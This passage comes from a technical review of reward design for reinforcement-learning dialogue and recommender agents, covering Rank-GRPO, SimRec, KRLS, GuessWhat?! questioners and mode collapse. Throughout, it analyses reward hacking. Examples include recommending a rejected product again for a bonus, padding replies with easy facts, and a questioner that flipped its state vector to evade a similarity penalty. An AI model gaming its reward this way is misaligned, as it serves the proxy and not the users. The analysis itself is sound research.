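Zhu and colleagues point out that ordinary GRPO scores the list as a whole, so weak titles near the end get credit for good ones at the beginning. The same must hold for repeats: a title that appears for the second time in eighteenth place becomes more probable if the first few films were good enough. Rank-GRPO instead compares the titles in each position with those in the same position in the other sampled lists. In its best-performing version, a title gets credit only for its own score. A repeat then gets a negative advantage if another list has a correct film in that position. If no list has a correct film there, every title in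 that position gets an advantage of 0, and the repeat isn't penalized.

This finer credit improved the recommendations. With a 3-billion-parameter model, recall in the top twenty (the share of the user's liked films that the list contains) was 0.154 after imitation training, 0.219 after GRPO and 0.237 after Rank-GRPO. With a half-billion-parameter model, recall was 0.180 after GRPO and 0.205 after Rank-GRPO. The differences are several times the standard errors. These results don't show how much the treatment of duplicates contributed, because repeats scored 0 under both methods. The effect of the length penalties is also unknown, because the main ablation keeps them and removes the imitation training or parts of its data preparation.

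### SimRec's small bonus for each recommendation

*SimRec* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) again lets the agent choose between asking and recommending. It trains a 4-billion-parameter language model as a shopping agent that can search a catalogue, inspect a product, look up the user's long-term preferences, ask a question or recommend a product. After a rejection, the simulated user explains what is missing and the agent can try again, until it reaches a fixed limit on recommendations. Each whole session gets one score, and GRPO compares eight sessions for the same request.

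| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The final recommendation is a target product | 1 |
| Best ranking of the target in any search that found something new | 0 to 1 |
| At least one valid search | 0.03 |
| At least one valid product inspection | 0.01 |
| At least one valid look-up of preferences | 0.01 |
| Each recommendation with a product number and a description | 0.01 |
| Repeating the search query after the user's first correction | −0.05 |
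| Each turn after the fourth | −0.02, to a maximum of −0.20 |

The agent receives 0.01 for each properly formatted recommendation, whether or not the product is right, so this reward is effectively a recommendation bonus. It is a hundredth of the reward for success. From the fifth turn on, each turn adds a length penalty twice the size of the bonus. The penalty reaches its maximum at the fourteenth turn, after which further recommendations would increase the total reward again, but the limit on attempts should keep that gain small.

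Under GRPO, though, a small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose all eight sessions fail and score the same on everything else, but four contain one recommendation and four contain two, all within the first four turns. The scores differ by only 0.01, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as if four sessions had succeeded and four had failed. Exact ties on everything else are probably uncommon, since the ranking score usually differs from session to session. They are most likely for hard requests where no search finds the target, and the bonus for trying again may then be the only thing left to learn from. A designer who uses GRPO should check how often groups tie on the main reward before calling a bonus negligible.

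The total also cannot fall below 0 or rise above 2.5. The lower limit weakens the penalties where they might help most. In a session where the agent never finds the target, it may receive 0.05 for using its tools and 0.02 for two recommendations. Once the penalties reach 0.07, further turns and repeated queries no longer lower the total.

SimRec's repetition penalty applies only if the best search query before the user's first correction is the same as the best one after it, ignoring trivial differences, so changing a single word avoids it. A separate rule helps by giving a search a ranking score only if the query is new and finds at least one new product. Neither rule covers recommendations. As the reward is written, an agent would earn another 0.01 for recommending the same rejected product again.

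There is little sign that the bonus did harm. On the Amazon C4 shopping requests, the trained agent used 9.05 turns per session, against 6.28 for the untrained model, despite the penalty for length. It made 5.19 tool calls per session, against 2.43. If each tool call takes one turn, both models spent about 3.9 turns on recommendations and questions, and all the extra turns went into searching and checking. On the other dataset, ESCI, the agent went on to succeed in the same session after 4.34% of failed first recommendations, up from 1.93% before training. Its overall success rate there rose from 21.2% to 24.1%.

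Zhang and colleagues tested parts of SimRec's reward by removing them one at a time. The scores below are from ESCI after 500 steps, about halfway through training.

| Reward used in training | Ranking score (NDCG@100) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 32.4 | 17.2% |
| Without the reward for success | 25.5 | 14.3% |
| Without the ranking score | 26.2 | 14.6% |
| Without the tool rewards | 25.5 | 14.3% |

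Taken at face value, this shows that tool rewards worth at most 0.05 mattered as much as a success reward of 1. That would fit with GRPO's rescaling, but the result calls for caution because the untrained model scored 32.2 and 21.2% in the main test. Even the full reward had therefore not yet improved the success rate at this point, and each of the reduced rewards had apparently made the agent worse than no training. The three reduced versions also scored suspiciously alike, as if removing any term disturbed training in much the same way. Zhang and colleagues did not test removing the recommendation bonus, the length penalty or the repetition penalty, the terms a designer worried about repetition would most want tested.

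The published weights for SimRec may also be incomplete. Sessions with two or fewer tool calls earned 2.24 points on average, but under the weights in the table, a session that succeeds with its first recommendation can earn only about 2.06.

### Simulated users who never get bored

All of these rewards depend on how the simulated user reacts to a bad recommendation. SAPIENT's user rejects each failed list the same way, however many came before it, and leaves only at the 15-turn limit. SimRec's user is a language model instructed to give helpful corrections, and its instructions include nothing about losing patience. Neither user leaves early, so the agent's only penalty for an extra recommendation is the one the designer set.

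The two-action example assumed that the user always stays after a failed recommendation. If half of these users leave instead, the agent that recommends straight away makes only 1.4 recommendations on average, and its reward without a bonus falls from 0.216 to 0.168. The bonus needed to make an agent skip the question then rises from 0.26 to about 0.65. A bonus of 0.4 therefore teaches the agent not to ask when the simulated user always stays, but would leave the better policy of asking first in place when half of the users leave after a failure.

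Sun and Zhang's simulated user is at the other extreme and leaves after one failed recommendation. This makes repetition impossible, but the agent also never learns what to do after a rejection. Real users presumably fall in between, and they differ from one another.

In *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, a paper presented at a workshop in May 2026, Zvi and Kaminka built this kind of boredom into both the simulated user and the recommender. Their work started from ElliQ, a home robot that suggests activities to older people, such as games, conversations and health check-ins. The robot has only about 150 activities, and some of them are meant to recur, so it has to learn how long to wait before repeating one. If the user accepts a suggestion, the robot can make another, but the first rejection ends the session. The recommender earns 1 for an acceptance and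 0 for a rejection, so a rejected suggestion also means losing any reward it could have earned later in the session.

In Zvi and Kaminka's model, each user has a boredom threshold and an acceptance probability for each activity. The user always refuses to repeat an activity until the time set by the threshold has passed, and then accepts it with that probability. They also tested a version in which the threshold limits how often an activity can come up within a window of 14 sessions.

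The recommender first narrows down the threshold by a kind of binary search, suggesting the activity after different gaps and checking whether the user ever accepts. Once it has found the threshold, it stops suggesting the activity too early and uses a bandit algorithm to learn how much the user likes it. A bandit algorithm tries several options and gradually favours the ones that give the most reward. The comparison systems used the same bandit algorithms without learning any thresholds. No system could suggest an activity again in the same session after the user had accepted it.

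Zvi and Kaminka took 117 user profiles and 42 activities from the company's data, simulated 3,000 sessions per user, and repeated the simulation 50 times. The table shows the average number of accepted suggestions per session over the last 500 sessions with Thompson sampling, the better of their two bandit algorithms.

| Type of boredom | Activities | Without learned thresholds | With learned thresholds |
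|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap between suggestions | 42 | 2.49 | 4.58 |
| Limit on frequency | 42 | 5.22 | 7.08 |
| Minimum gap between suggestions | 149 | 7.33 | 14.49 |
| Limit on frequency | 149 | 14.37 | 25.07 |

The gains are large, but the simulated users were built to behave exactly as the method assumes, with a sharp threshold for each activity. Most of the thresholds were random numbers rather than measurements of real people's boredom. The results show that the method can find such thresholds if they exist. In a further test with ElliQ's actual waiting times, the gain was smaller, from 9.62 to 12.97 accepted suggestions, and the test covered only one representative user.

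Learning was also slow. With 42 activities, the recommender needed an average of 562 sessions to find the minimum gaps and 1,009 to find the frequency limits. At two sessions a day, the rate in one of Zvi and Kaminka's examples, 562 sessions would take about nine months. Starting from better guesses and testing the most popular activities first cut the time by about 40% for one user.

The evidence from real people is weaker. In an eight-week trial with 34 users, a bandit algorithm chose activities subject to waiting times the company had set by hand. Acceptance rose from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% under the company's existing rules. Zvi and Kaminka take this as support for modelling boredom. However, the existing rules also used waiting times, and the trial had no group without them, so the improvement may come from learning what each user liked.

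Their model covers boredom with activities from one session to the next, whereas a user who hears "[film] is a good comedy" five times in one conversation is bored with the wording, even if every film is new. To apply the idea here, a designer would give the simulated user a memory for sentence patterns and a chance of leaving that grows as they recur. The agent would then risk losing the rest of the conversation by repeating a sentence, so the reward would not need a separate penalty for reusing a template. But the designer would still have to find out from real users how quickly that chance should grow, because guessing would only replace a hand-set number in the reward with one in the simulator.

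## Setting the reward for informative wording and questions

The recommendation bonus affects how often an agent recommends, while the way the designer scores informativeness affects what the agent tells the user about a film and which questions it asks first. A program cannot directly check whether a reply tells the user something useful, so the designer has to score something it can check: the words in the reply, the probability a language model assigns to them, or the change in the agent's own estimate of what the user wants. An agent can score well on each of these without telling the user anything useful, in several cases by repeating itself.

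### Word lists and keywords

The simplest rule compares the reply with a list of words. Zhan and colleagues used a rule of this kind, which gave the full 5 points for a single genre word or the wrong actor's name. Giving a point for every informative word would not help much, because the agent could earn 4 points by calling each film "a funny, romantic, scary comedy". Neither score depends on the film, the user or what the agent said a turn earlier.

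A stricter rule compares the words with those in a human reply. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *KRLS*, trained an agent on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. Their key words are the facts the user needs, such as a phone number or an address, which the training data represents by placeholders. The reward scores the agent's reply one token at a time:

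- A token that matches the human reply scores 1.
- A wrong token in the place of a key word scores −1.
- Any other wrong token scores the probability that a separate supervised model gives it, between 0 and 1.

The score at a key word is then multiplied by a factor greater than 1. During training, the agent samples one token for each position in the human reply, so it can't gain reward by padding its own reply.

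The reward improved the content of the replies. The agent offered a suitable hotel, train or other option in 89.2% of conversations, up from 86.0% with supervised training, and answered every request in 80.3%, up from 77.4%. Crowd workers compared the two agents' replies at 50 points in the test conversations. They found the reward-trained agent's replies more informative in 60.7% of judgements and the supervised agent's in 26.7%. They found the supervised agent's replies more fluent in 48.0% of judgements and the reward-trained agent's in 34.7%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

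The agent earns this reward most reliably by reproducing the human reply. This works for a phone number, since only one is correct, but less well for a film recommendation, where the agent loses points for a true and useful detail if the human mentioned a different one. The partial credit for other wrong tokens also favours wording to which the supervised model already assigned high probability, including its stock phrases. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has difficulty learning replies very different from the examples. They also treat each turn as a separate training episode, so the agent is not penalised for reusing a sentence from the previous turn if it fits the human reply.

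### Penalties for dull replies and similar turns

An agent that only chats has no specific fact, such as a phone number, to get right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) used a network trained on about 80 million pairs of film and television subtitles. Such networks often answered "I don't know" whatever the input. When two copies talked to each other, they got stuck repeating themselves, and in one conversation both said "See you later" until the end.

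The reward that Li and colleagues designed has three terms. The first penalises a reply that invites a dull answer. They wrote a list $S$ of eight dull answers, such as "I have no idea", and used the supervised network to estimate how likely each was to follow the agent's reply $a$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S} \sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{N_s} \log p(s \mid a)$$

$N_S$ is the number of dull answers and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in the answer $s$. If each token of a dull answer has a probability of 0.3 on average, $r_1$ is about 1.2, and if the probability is 0.1, $r_1$ is about 2.3. $r_1$ doesn't measure how informative the reply itself is. An agent can easily raise it by ending with a question, since "Why are you asking?" gives the other speaker something specific to answer.

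The second term penalises similarity between one agent's consecutive turns. The network turns each utterance into a vector $h$, and the reward is

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}})$$

where $p_i$ and $p_{i+1}$ are the two turns. Two identical turns have a cosine of 1 and earn 0. The reward grows faster and faster as the turns become less alike. Reducing the cosine from 0.9 to 0.8 adds 0.12, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.69. An agent that has already stopped repeating itself can therefore gain even more by changing the subject.

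The third term keeps the reply connected to the conversation:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a} \log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}} \log p_{\text{backward}}(q_i \mid a)$$

The first part is high when the reply $a$ is probable after the last two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The second part is high when a network trained in the reverse direction can predict the other speaker's turn $q_i$ from the reply. "I don't know" fits after almost anything, so it scores low on the second part. A reply that echoes the other speaker's words probably scores high on it, because the repeated words make $q_i$ easier to predict. Li and colleagues weighted the coherence term at 0.5 and the other two terms at 0.25 each.

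Training started from a model already trained on the third reward term, because the plain supervised network produced too many dull replies to learn from. The two agents talked to each other for two turns at first and later for up to five. Their conversations opened with lines that the supervised network was unlikely to answer with "I don't know what you are talking about".

### Longer conversations with longer loops

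Li and colleagues tested the agents on 1,000 opening messages. A conversation ended when an agent gave one of eight dull replies or a reply that shared more than 80% of its words with the agent's own previous turn. The diversity columns below give distinct-1 for single words and distinct-2 for word pairs.

| Model | Average turns | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 2.68 | 0.0062 | 0.015 |
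| Mutual information (similar to the third term) | 3.40 | 0.011 | 0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning with all three terms | 4.48 | 0.017 | 0.041 |

The gain in length is partly circular, because the reward targets the same two faults that end a conversation. Human judgements are better evidence. Judges compared 200 simulated conversations and preferred those from the full-reward model in 72% of cases, against 12% for the mutual-information model. They also found the full-reward model's single replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%, but preferred their general quality by only 40% to 36%, so nearly all of the benefit showed up over several turns.

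The side effects follow from the reward formulas. Li and colleagues noticed that the agent tended to end its turn with a question. It does so in four of their nine sample replies, while the mutual-information model does so once. The agent also sometimes switched to a less relevant topic, which they describe as a trade-off between relevance and repetition.

The third side effect was a longer loop. One agent asks "How old are you?", then answers "Daniel", then says "Twelve. What's your name?", and then asks about age again, while the other goes through the same three lines. No turn resembles the same agent's previous turn, so the similarity penalty doesn't discourage the loop. The agents also saw only the last two turns of the conversation, so neither could tell that it had asked before. The test doesn't detect the loop either, so a conversation caught in it would continue until the limit on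 turns and raise the average length.

Li and colleagues did not test the dull-reply and similarity terms separately, so it isn't clear which one lengthened the conversations. A designer who reuses the similarity penalty should compare each turn with all of the agent's earlier turns and include those turns in the policy's input.

### Information gain

A question can be fluent, relevant and new, yet tell the agent nothing it can use. Information gain measures a question by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user means. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

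$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that item $x$ is the right one. The unit is the bit. The information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after the answer:

$$IG(q) = H(X) - \sum_a p(a)\, H(X \mid a)$$

Suppose the user has one of eight films in mind and all eight are equally likely. The entropy is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Four of the films are comedies, so the agent asks "Is it a comedy?" Either answer leaves four equally likely films and an entropy of 2 bits, so the question is worth one bit. If the agent asks it again, the question is worth zero bits, because the agent already has the answer and the probabilities do not change.

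Naming a single film provides less information than asking the comedy question. The user says yes one time in eight, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise, seven films remain, with 2.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. By this measure, an early recommendation is a rather poor question. Asking "Do you like good films?" provides no information, since everybody says yes.

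A repeated question gives zero information only if the user's answers are reliable. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, the comedy question gives only 0.53 bits, and asking it again gives another 0.21, provided the errors in the two answers are independent. Scoring every repeat as zero would therefore undervalue a useful check.

The designer rarely knows the true probabilities, so the agent computes information gain from a trained model's estimate. An answer that concentrates that estimate on the wrong item reduces entropy just as much as one that concentrates it on the right item. The easiest way to earn this reward is to ask whichever question changes the estimate most, whether or not it helps identify the right item.

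### Paying for the final guess

Trained questioners constantly repeated questions that had already been answered, although by this reasoning an agent trying to find an item should never do so. Much of the evidence comes from GuessWhat?!, a game in which one program secretly chooses an object in a photograph, another (the questioner) asks yes-or-no questions about it, and a third (the guesser) picks an object based on the answers. In 2017 Strub and colleagues trained the questioner by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

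In *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation*, Pang and Wang (2019) measured the share of games in which such agents repeated at least one question. It was 93.5% for an early agent with only supervised training and 96.47% for the agent of Strub and colleagues, which was trained with a reward. Repetition was therefore already common without the reward, and the reward did not reduce it.

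A reward for the final guess barely distinguishes useful questions from wasted ones. If the agent asks three good questions and repeats them, and the guesser then finds the object, all the questions receive the same credit. A repeat lowers the agent's reward only when it takes the place of a question that would have changed the outcome.

### Information gain less a cost

Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues (2019), in *What Should I Ask?*, scored each question in GuessWhat?! by information gain less a cost:

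$$RIG(q) = \tau(q) - C(q)$$

The gain $\tau(q)$ measures how far the guesser's probabilities move after the answer. The cost $C(q)$ equals $\tau(q)$ if the agent has already asked the question in that game and 0 otherwise, so a repeated question scores zero. Without the cost, the agent could earn points by repeating questions. In theory a repeated question has no information gain, but the guesser is a neural network that picked the wrong object 35.8% of the time, and its estimate can shift when it reads the same question and answer twice.

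The agent receives the sum of these scores only if the final guess is correct, which stops it from profiting by making the guesser confident about the wrong object. Shukla and colleagues also multiplied the gain by a measure of skewness, to favour questions that concentrate the probability on a few objects:

$$\beta(q) = \frac{3(\mu - m)}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$, $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean, median and standard deviation of the guesser's probabilities. This factor applies from the second question on.

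The table compares these rewards with the original reward for a correct guess. In each case the agent always chose the most probable next word.

| Reward | Correct guesses, new images | Correct guesses, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess only (Strub and colleagues) | 58.6% | 57.5% |
| Information gain | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Information gain with skewness | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| With skewness and the cost for repeats | 58.8% | 63.0% |

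Rewarding information gain alone worked less well than rewarding only the correct guess. Adding skewness brought most of the improvement, and the penalty for repeats added about one point. On new images, the full reward was barely better than rewarding only the correct guess, and Pang and Wang report 56.3% for the agent of Strub and colleagues with the same number of questions, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

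The effect on repetition was clearer. Shukla and colleagues counted 0.82 repeated questions per conversation for the earlier agent and 0.27 for their own. A second version kept the simple reward and added the information-gain score to the supervised training objective instead. It repeated slightly more questions, 0.36 per conversation, but guessed more accurately. When both agents sampled their words, it was correct 65.8% of the time on new images, against 64.1% for the first version. For comparison, people find the object in 84.4% of games.

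The average of 0.82 repeats per conversation is inconsistent with Pang and Wang's finding that 96.47% of the same earlier agent's games contain a repeat, which would make the average at least 0.96. The two teams must have counted repeats differently or tested the agent under different conditions, so their figures shouldn't be compared directly.

Shukla and colleagues write that the penalty covers synonymous questions, but their formula covers only questions identical to an earlier one, so "Is it a person?" followed by "Is it a human?" would incur no penalty. The reward can also favour a repeat over a weak new question. Suppose there are eight objects, the first question has told the agent nothing, and the second rules out two. The remaining six have a probability of 0.167 each, so the median is above the mean of 0.125 and the skewness factor $\beta$ is about −1.7. The second question has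 reduced the uncertainty by 0.42 bits but gets a negative score, while repeating the first would have scored zero. A designer who adopts the formula should at least stop $\beta$ from going below zero.

### Paying for progress every round

If the problem were only that the reward came too late, a reward in every round should have solved it. Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, studied an agent with just such a reward. Their questioner, Q-Bot, reads a one-line description of a hidden image and asks a second agent, A-Bot, ten questions about it. After each answer Q-Bot predicts a vector $\hat{y}_t$ that represents the image, and both agents are rewarded by how much closer the prediction has come to the true vector $y$:

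$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat{y}_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2$$

A repeated question doesn't improve the prediction, so it should earn a reward of about 0. Each question also earns credit only for its own round, so good questions in other rounds can't raise its reward. Q-Bot still asked only 6.70 different questions out of ten on average, hardly more than the 6.57 it asked before reinforcement learning.

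Murahari and colleagues traced the repetition to Q-Bot's internal state, the vector from which it generates the next question, which changed less and less from round to round. Similar states led to the same question, and the same question and answer barely changed the state. A reward of 0 does little to stop this repetition. In REINFORCE without a baseline, it leaves the weights unchanged, so the repeated question becomes less likely only if the agent also tries other questions and gets higher rewards for them.

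Their first remedy was to penalise the cosine similarity between successive states. The network found a way around it by learning to flip the direction of the vector each round, and it then repeated its questions in alternate rounds. They replaced the cosine with the difference in length between the two vectors:

$$\Delta_t = \big|\, \lVert s_{t-1} \rVert - \lVert s_t \rVert \,\big|$$

Training maximises a function of $\Delta_t$ that rises quadratically for small differences and linearly above 0.1. This function is an extra term in the training objective, not a reward for what the agent says, and it was also used during supervised training.

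| Training of Q-Bot | Different questions out of 10 | Questions not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.57 | 51 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement | 6.70 | 71 |
| Supervised with the diversity term | 7.45 | 146 |
| Both stages with the diversity term | 8.19 | 449 |

Reinforcement learning increased the number of different questions by 0.13 without the diversity term and by 0.74 with it, likely because a more varied questioner produces a wider range of questions to reinforce. The agents also became significantly better at identifying the image, and people rated their conversations as more consistent, fluent and detailed. A-Bot did not improve significantly at answering human questions.

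Human questions became less probable under the new Q-Bot, with an average negative log-likelihood of 10.80 compared with 9.94, although Murahari and colleagues regard this as comparable relevance. In principle, Q-Bot could also satisfy the new term by alternating between long and short state vectors, just as it had earlier flipped the vector's direction. The researchers therefore checked how often a question came back two rounds later, and found that about 15% did, compared with 22% for the supervised agent. This check is useful whenever a reward penalises similarity between neighbouring turns, and it would have caught the loop about names and ages if extended to a gap of three.

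### Keeping track of the answers

Pang and Wang kept the reward unchanged and had the agent update its representation of the photograph after each answer. Earlier questioners in GuessWhat?! used the same representation from the first question to the last, even after an answer had ruled out half the objects. The new agent, VDST, starts with equal weights on 36 regions of the photograph. After each answer, it multiplies each region's weight by how well the region matches the question and answer, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The weighted regions supply the visual input for the next question.

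The agent still earned 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, but it repeated a question in only 21.9% of games, compared with 52.19% for the best earlier system. With up to eight questions, it found the object in 67.7% of games with new images, compared with 56.3% for Strub and colleagues' agent.

The memory may not be the only cause of the improvement, because VDST also used different image features and a new way of comparing objects. Removing the updates lowered its success rate from 64.4% to 60.9% in five-question games, but Pang and Wang did not report how this affected repetition.

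Another comparison supports their explanation. When the limit rose from five to eight questions, VDST's success rate rose from 64.4% to 67.7%, while the success rate of Strub and colleagues' agent fell from 58.4% to 56.3%. But when the older agent sampled its words at random instead of always choosing the most probable one, the same increase in the limit raised its success rate from 56.5% to 60.8%. Random sampling makes an exact repeat less likely.

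Pang and Wang measured only repetition within a game, but VDST was quite uniform across games. In 67.88% of its conversations it followed the same plan, asking about types of object until it heard "yes" and then about attributes such as location. Human players did this in 22.38% of theirs. VDST scored 0.150 on the measure of vocabulary, and people scored 0.731. An efficient strategy is bound to look similar from game to game. That doesn't matter in a guessing game, but it might be a problem in a recommender that asked every returning user the same questions.

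### Filling in a preference profile

Recommenders built on large language models can keep track of a user's answers in words. In *Towards Effective Structured Context Modeling for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented DREAMS, a film recommender that stores the user's likes and dislikes in named fields for genre, actor and director. If the user says they are not a big fan of Spike Lee's style, the system records the dislike in the director field. Before each reply, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue and scores them by a weighted sum of four terms. The exploration term rewards actions that fill an empty field or clarify a doubtful one. The retrieval term measures how well the top search result matches the attributes the simulated user wants. A third term reflects the user's reaction, and a fourth deducts points for long or repetitive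 conversations. DREAMS uses these scores to choose its next action and does not train the language model on them, so a flaw in the reward can't gradually change the agent's wording.

The exploration term is a practical substitute for information gain. It doesn't require a probability for every film in the catalogue, and it gives no reward for asking about a field that is already clear. However, stock questions easily satisfy it. An agent that always asks about genre, then actor, then director fills all three fields, even if the user doesn't care who directed a film. Information gain would give the director question a low score if the answer hardly changed which films were suitable. The retrieval term may have a similar effect, since it favours questions whose answers improve the search.

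Zhang and colleagues also tested how well seven existing recommenders chose when to ask and when to recommend. They counted a question as an error if the system could already find a suitable film, and a recommendation as an error if it could not. Error rates ranged from 44.3%, for a version of SAPIENT adapted to a language model, to 57.0%. DREAMS reduced elicitation errors by 9.35% on average, but this figure is for the whole system, not the exploration term alone.

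### Grading detail and accuracy together

Zhan and colleagues planned to replace their all-or-nothing bonus with a graded one. If the agent is a language model, a designer could have a second model split each reply into claims and check them against a film database. The result depends on how the designer combines the number of claims with their accuracy.

In an invented example, the agent can make four claims about a film, with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of being true. The table shows which claims would earn the agent the highest expected score under each of four rules.

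| Scoring rule | Best choice of claims | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of true claims | All four | 2.75 |
| Share of claims that are true | Only the first | 0.95 |
| 1 for a true claim, −1 for a false one | The first three | 1.90 |
| 1 for a true claim, −4 for a false one | The first two | 1.25 |

Counting true claims encourages the agent to invent details, since a false one costs nothing. Scoring the share of true claims has the opposite effect, because any claim less certain than the rest lowers the average. The agent then does best with one safe statement, which may well be the film's genre. A fixed penalty $c$ for a false claim lets the designer choose how sure the agent has to be. A claim with probability $p$ of being true is worth making if

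$$p - c(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{c}{1 + c}$$

With $c = 4$ the threshold is 0.8, so naming Kevin Hart as an actor in *Animal House* would no longer raise the agent's expected reward unless the agent was mistakenly sure he was in the film.

If every true claim earns a point, the agent could pad each recommendation with easily checked facts such as the film's running time, language and year of release. A small deduction for each word discourages this padding, but also discourages useful explanations of the same length. A more direct approach is to give points only for claims that bear on something the user has mentioned, though the grader then has to judge relevance and may accept a stock phrase such as "since you like comedies". Each claim should also earn points only once per conversation, much as SimRec scores a search only if the query is new.

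None of these rules makes the agent vary its sentences. An agent that says "[film] is a [genre] film with [actor]" at every turn makes two new claims each time, and it earns the full reward if both are true and relevant. Five such recommendations earn 10 points, the same as five differently worded ones with two true claims each.

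## Why training settles on a few phrases

Policy-gradient training usually narrows the mix of phrasings an agent learned from human conversations, even if the reward is the same for repeated and varied wording. This can happen even when a penalty makes the reward higher for varied wording, as it did with the film recommender of Zhan and colleagues.

### Two templates with the same reward

Suppose an agent has only three templates. It holds a score $z_i$ for each, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

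$$\pi(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

After supervised training, the agent uses template A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A and B both recommend a film with a genre word, which earns 6 points under Zhan and colleagues' rules. C is small talk and earns nothing. The average reward $\bar{r}$ is therefore 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8. On average, a REINFORCE update changes each score in proportion to

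$$\Delta z_i = \pi(i)\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

| Template | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6 | +1.2 | +0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 6 | +1.2 | +0.36 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −4.8 | −0.96 |

Suppose phrases A and B are equally good, but the agent uses A more often. A then appears in more of the samples and gets more of the credit, so its score rises by two-thirds more than B's on average. Subtracting a baseline makes the samples less noisy but doesn't change these average increases.

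If training continues in small steps, B first rises slightly, to about 31%, and then falls. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A is at about 78% and B at 21%, although every use of B earned the full 6 points. An agent that always picks its most probable reply would not show this change, because it would have used A every time from the start.

The same thing happens in GRPO. Suppose a group of eight replies contains A five times, B twice and C once, where A and B are good replies and C is a bad one. Each copy of A or B gets an advantage of about +0.38, and C gets −2.65. The update therefore reinforces A five times and B only twice.

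Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the problem to the training objective. They study language models whose answers an automatic checker marks right or wrong. A policy that always gives the same right answer scores the same as one that spreads its probability over all the right answers, so chance in sampling determines which one training produces. Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, a model from probability theory in which somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

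They tested the idea on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, which they trained with GRPO for 300 steps. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one took over in all five runs, and the entropy across the correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum. When all three started equal, one still took over in every run, but it wasn't always the same one: one output took over in three runs, and the other two in one run each. Starting out more common helps an output take over, but chance in the first batch can be enough.

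*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a stronger result for a similarly simple policy. Without a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (the KL term), training with REINFORCE or GRPO converges to a single option with probability 1 if the steps are small enough. This result assumes endless training, and real runs stop much earlier. Both analyses also give every answer its own score, whereas a language model's phrasings share weights. Learning to call one film "a good comedy" presumably makes the phrase more likely for other films too.

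The narrowing may be worst where rewards are easy to earn. Lochab and colleagues cite 2026 work by Plyusov and colleagues that found the strongest concentration on easy prompts, where most samples succeed. A recommendation bonus is similarly easy to earn, since any reply that names a film receives it. The average reward does not show the narrowing either. According to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), responses become repetitive while their quality stays high.

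### Credit for every turn of a successful dialogue

A dialogue has many turns but often only one score. Suppose the agent uses template A in all five turns, the user accepts the fifth film, and the dialogue scores 10 points above average. If the algorithm credits the whole dialogue's return to every turn, it reinforces A five times, although four of the five recommendations failed. If the agent had used five different templates, the algorithm would have reinforced each of them once.

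A failed dialogue likewise lowers template A's score five times. If the wording has no effect on success, these increases and decreases roughly cancel over many dialogues. But each dialogue changes A's score about five times as much as that of a template used once, so a few lucky dialogues early in training can put A's score well above the others. Counting only the reward from each turn onward hardly helps when the success comes at the end, because every earlier turn still gets credit for it.

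Repetition can also arise when an agent is rewarded for each round rather than for the whole dialogue. Murahari and colleagues trained a questioner this way, and it kept repeating itself.

### Better phrasings that seldom come up

If we add a template D to the example, with a reward of 12 and a probability of only 0.001, its reward is twice A's. But its expected change in score is 0.001 × (12 − 4.8), or about 0.007, compared with 0.60 for A. The scores of A and B rise so much faster that D's probability falls at first, by about 2% per update with a step size of 0.1.

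On average, D would catch up later, once A and B had stopped gaining. But the algorithm learns only from samples, and with eight samples per update, D comes up about once in 125 updates. Lochab and colleagues show that an answer whose probability is far below one divided by the number of samples gets almost no signal and becomes even less likely as other answers gain probability. A graded informativeness reward therefore does little to reinforce a thoughtful description that the agent hardly ever produces.

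GRPO also fails to discourage repetition when all the responses in a group are equally repetitive. If eight sampled conversations each use one template five times, every conversation scores 10 under Zhan and colleagues' payoffs, so the average is 10 and every advantage is 0. The penalty has lowered every score equally and doesn't move the policy away from repetition. If one of the eight had used five templates and scored 30, its advantage would have been +2.65 and that of the others −0.38. A repetition penalty in GRPO therefore works only while the agent still produces some variety, and raising the penalty has no effect on a group that has none.

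Other terms in the training objective, such as an entropy bonus that favours less predictable output, can still change the weights in such a group. Lochab and colleagues found that an entropy bonus spreads probability over wrong answers as well as right ones. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites Eysenbach and Levine, who showed that such a bonus may not prevent collapse once a policy has become confident in a mediocre solution.

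### The Echo Trap in RAGEN

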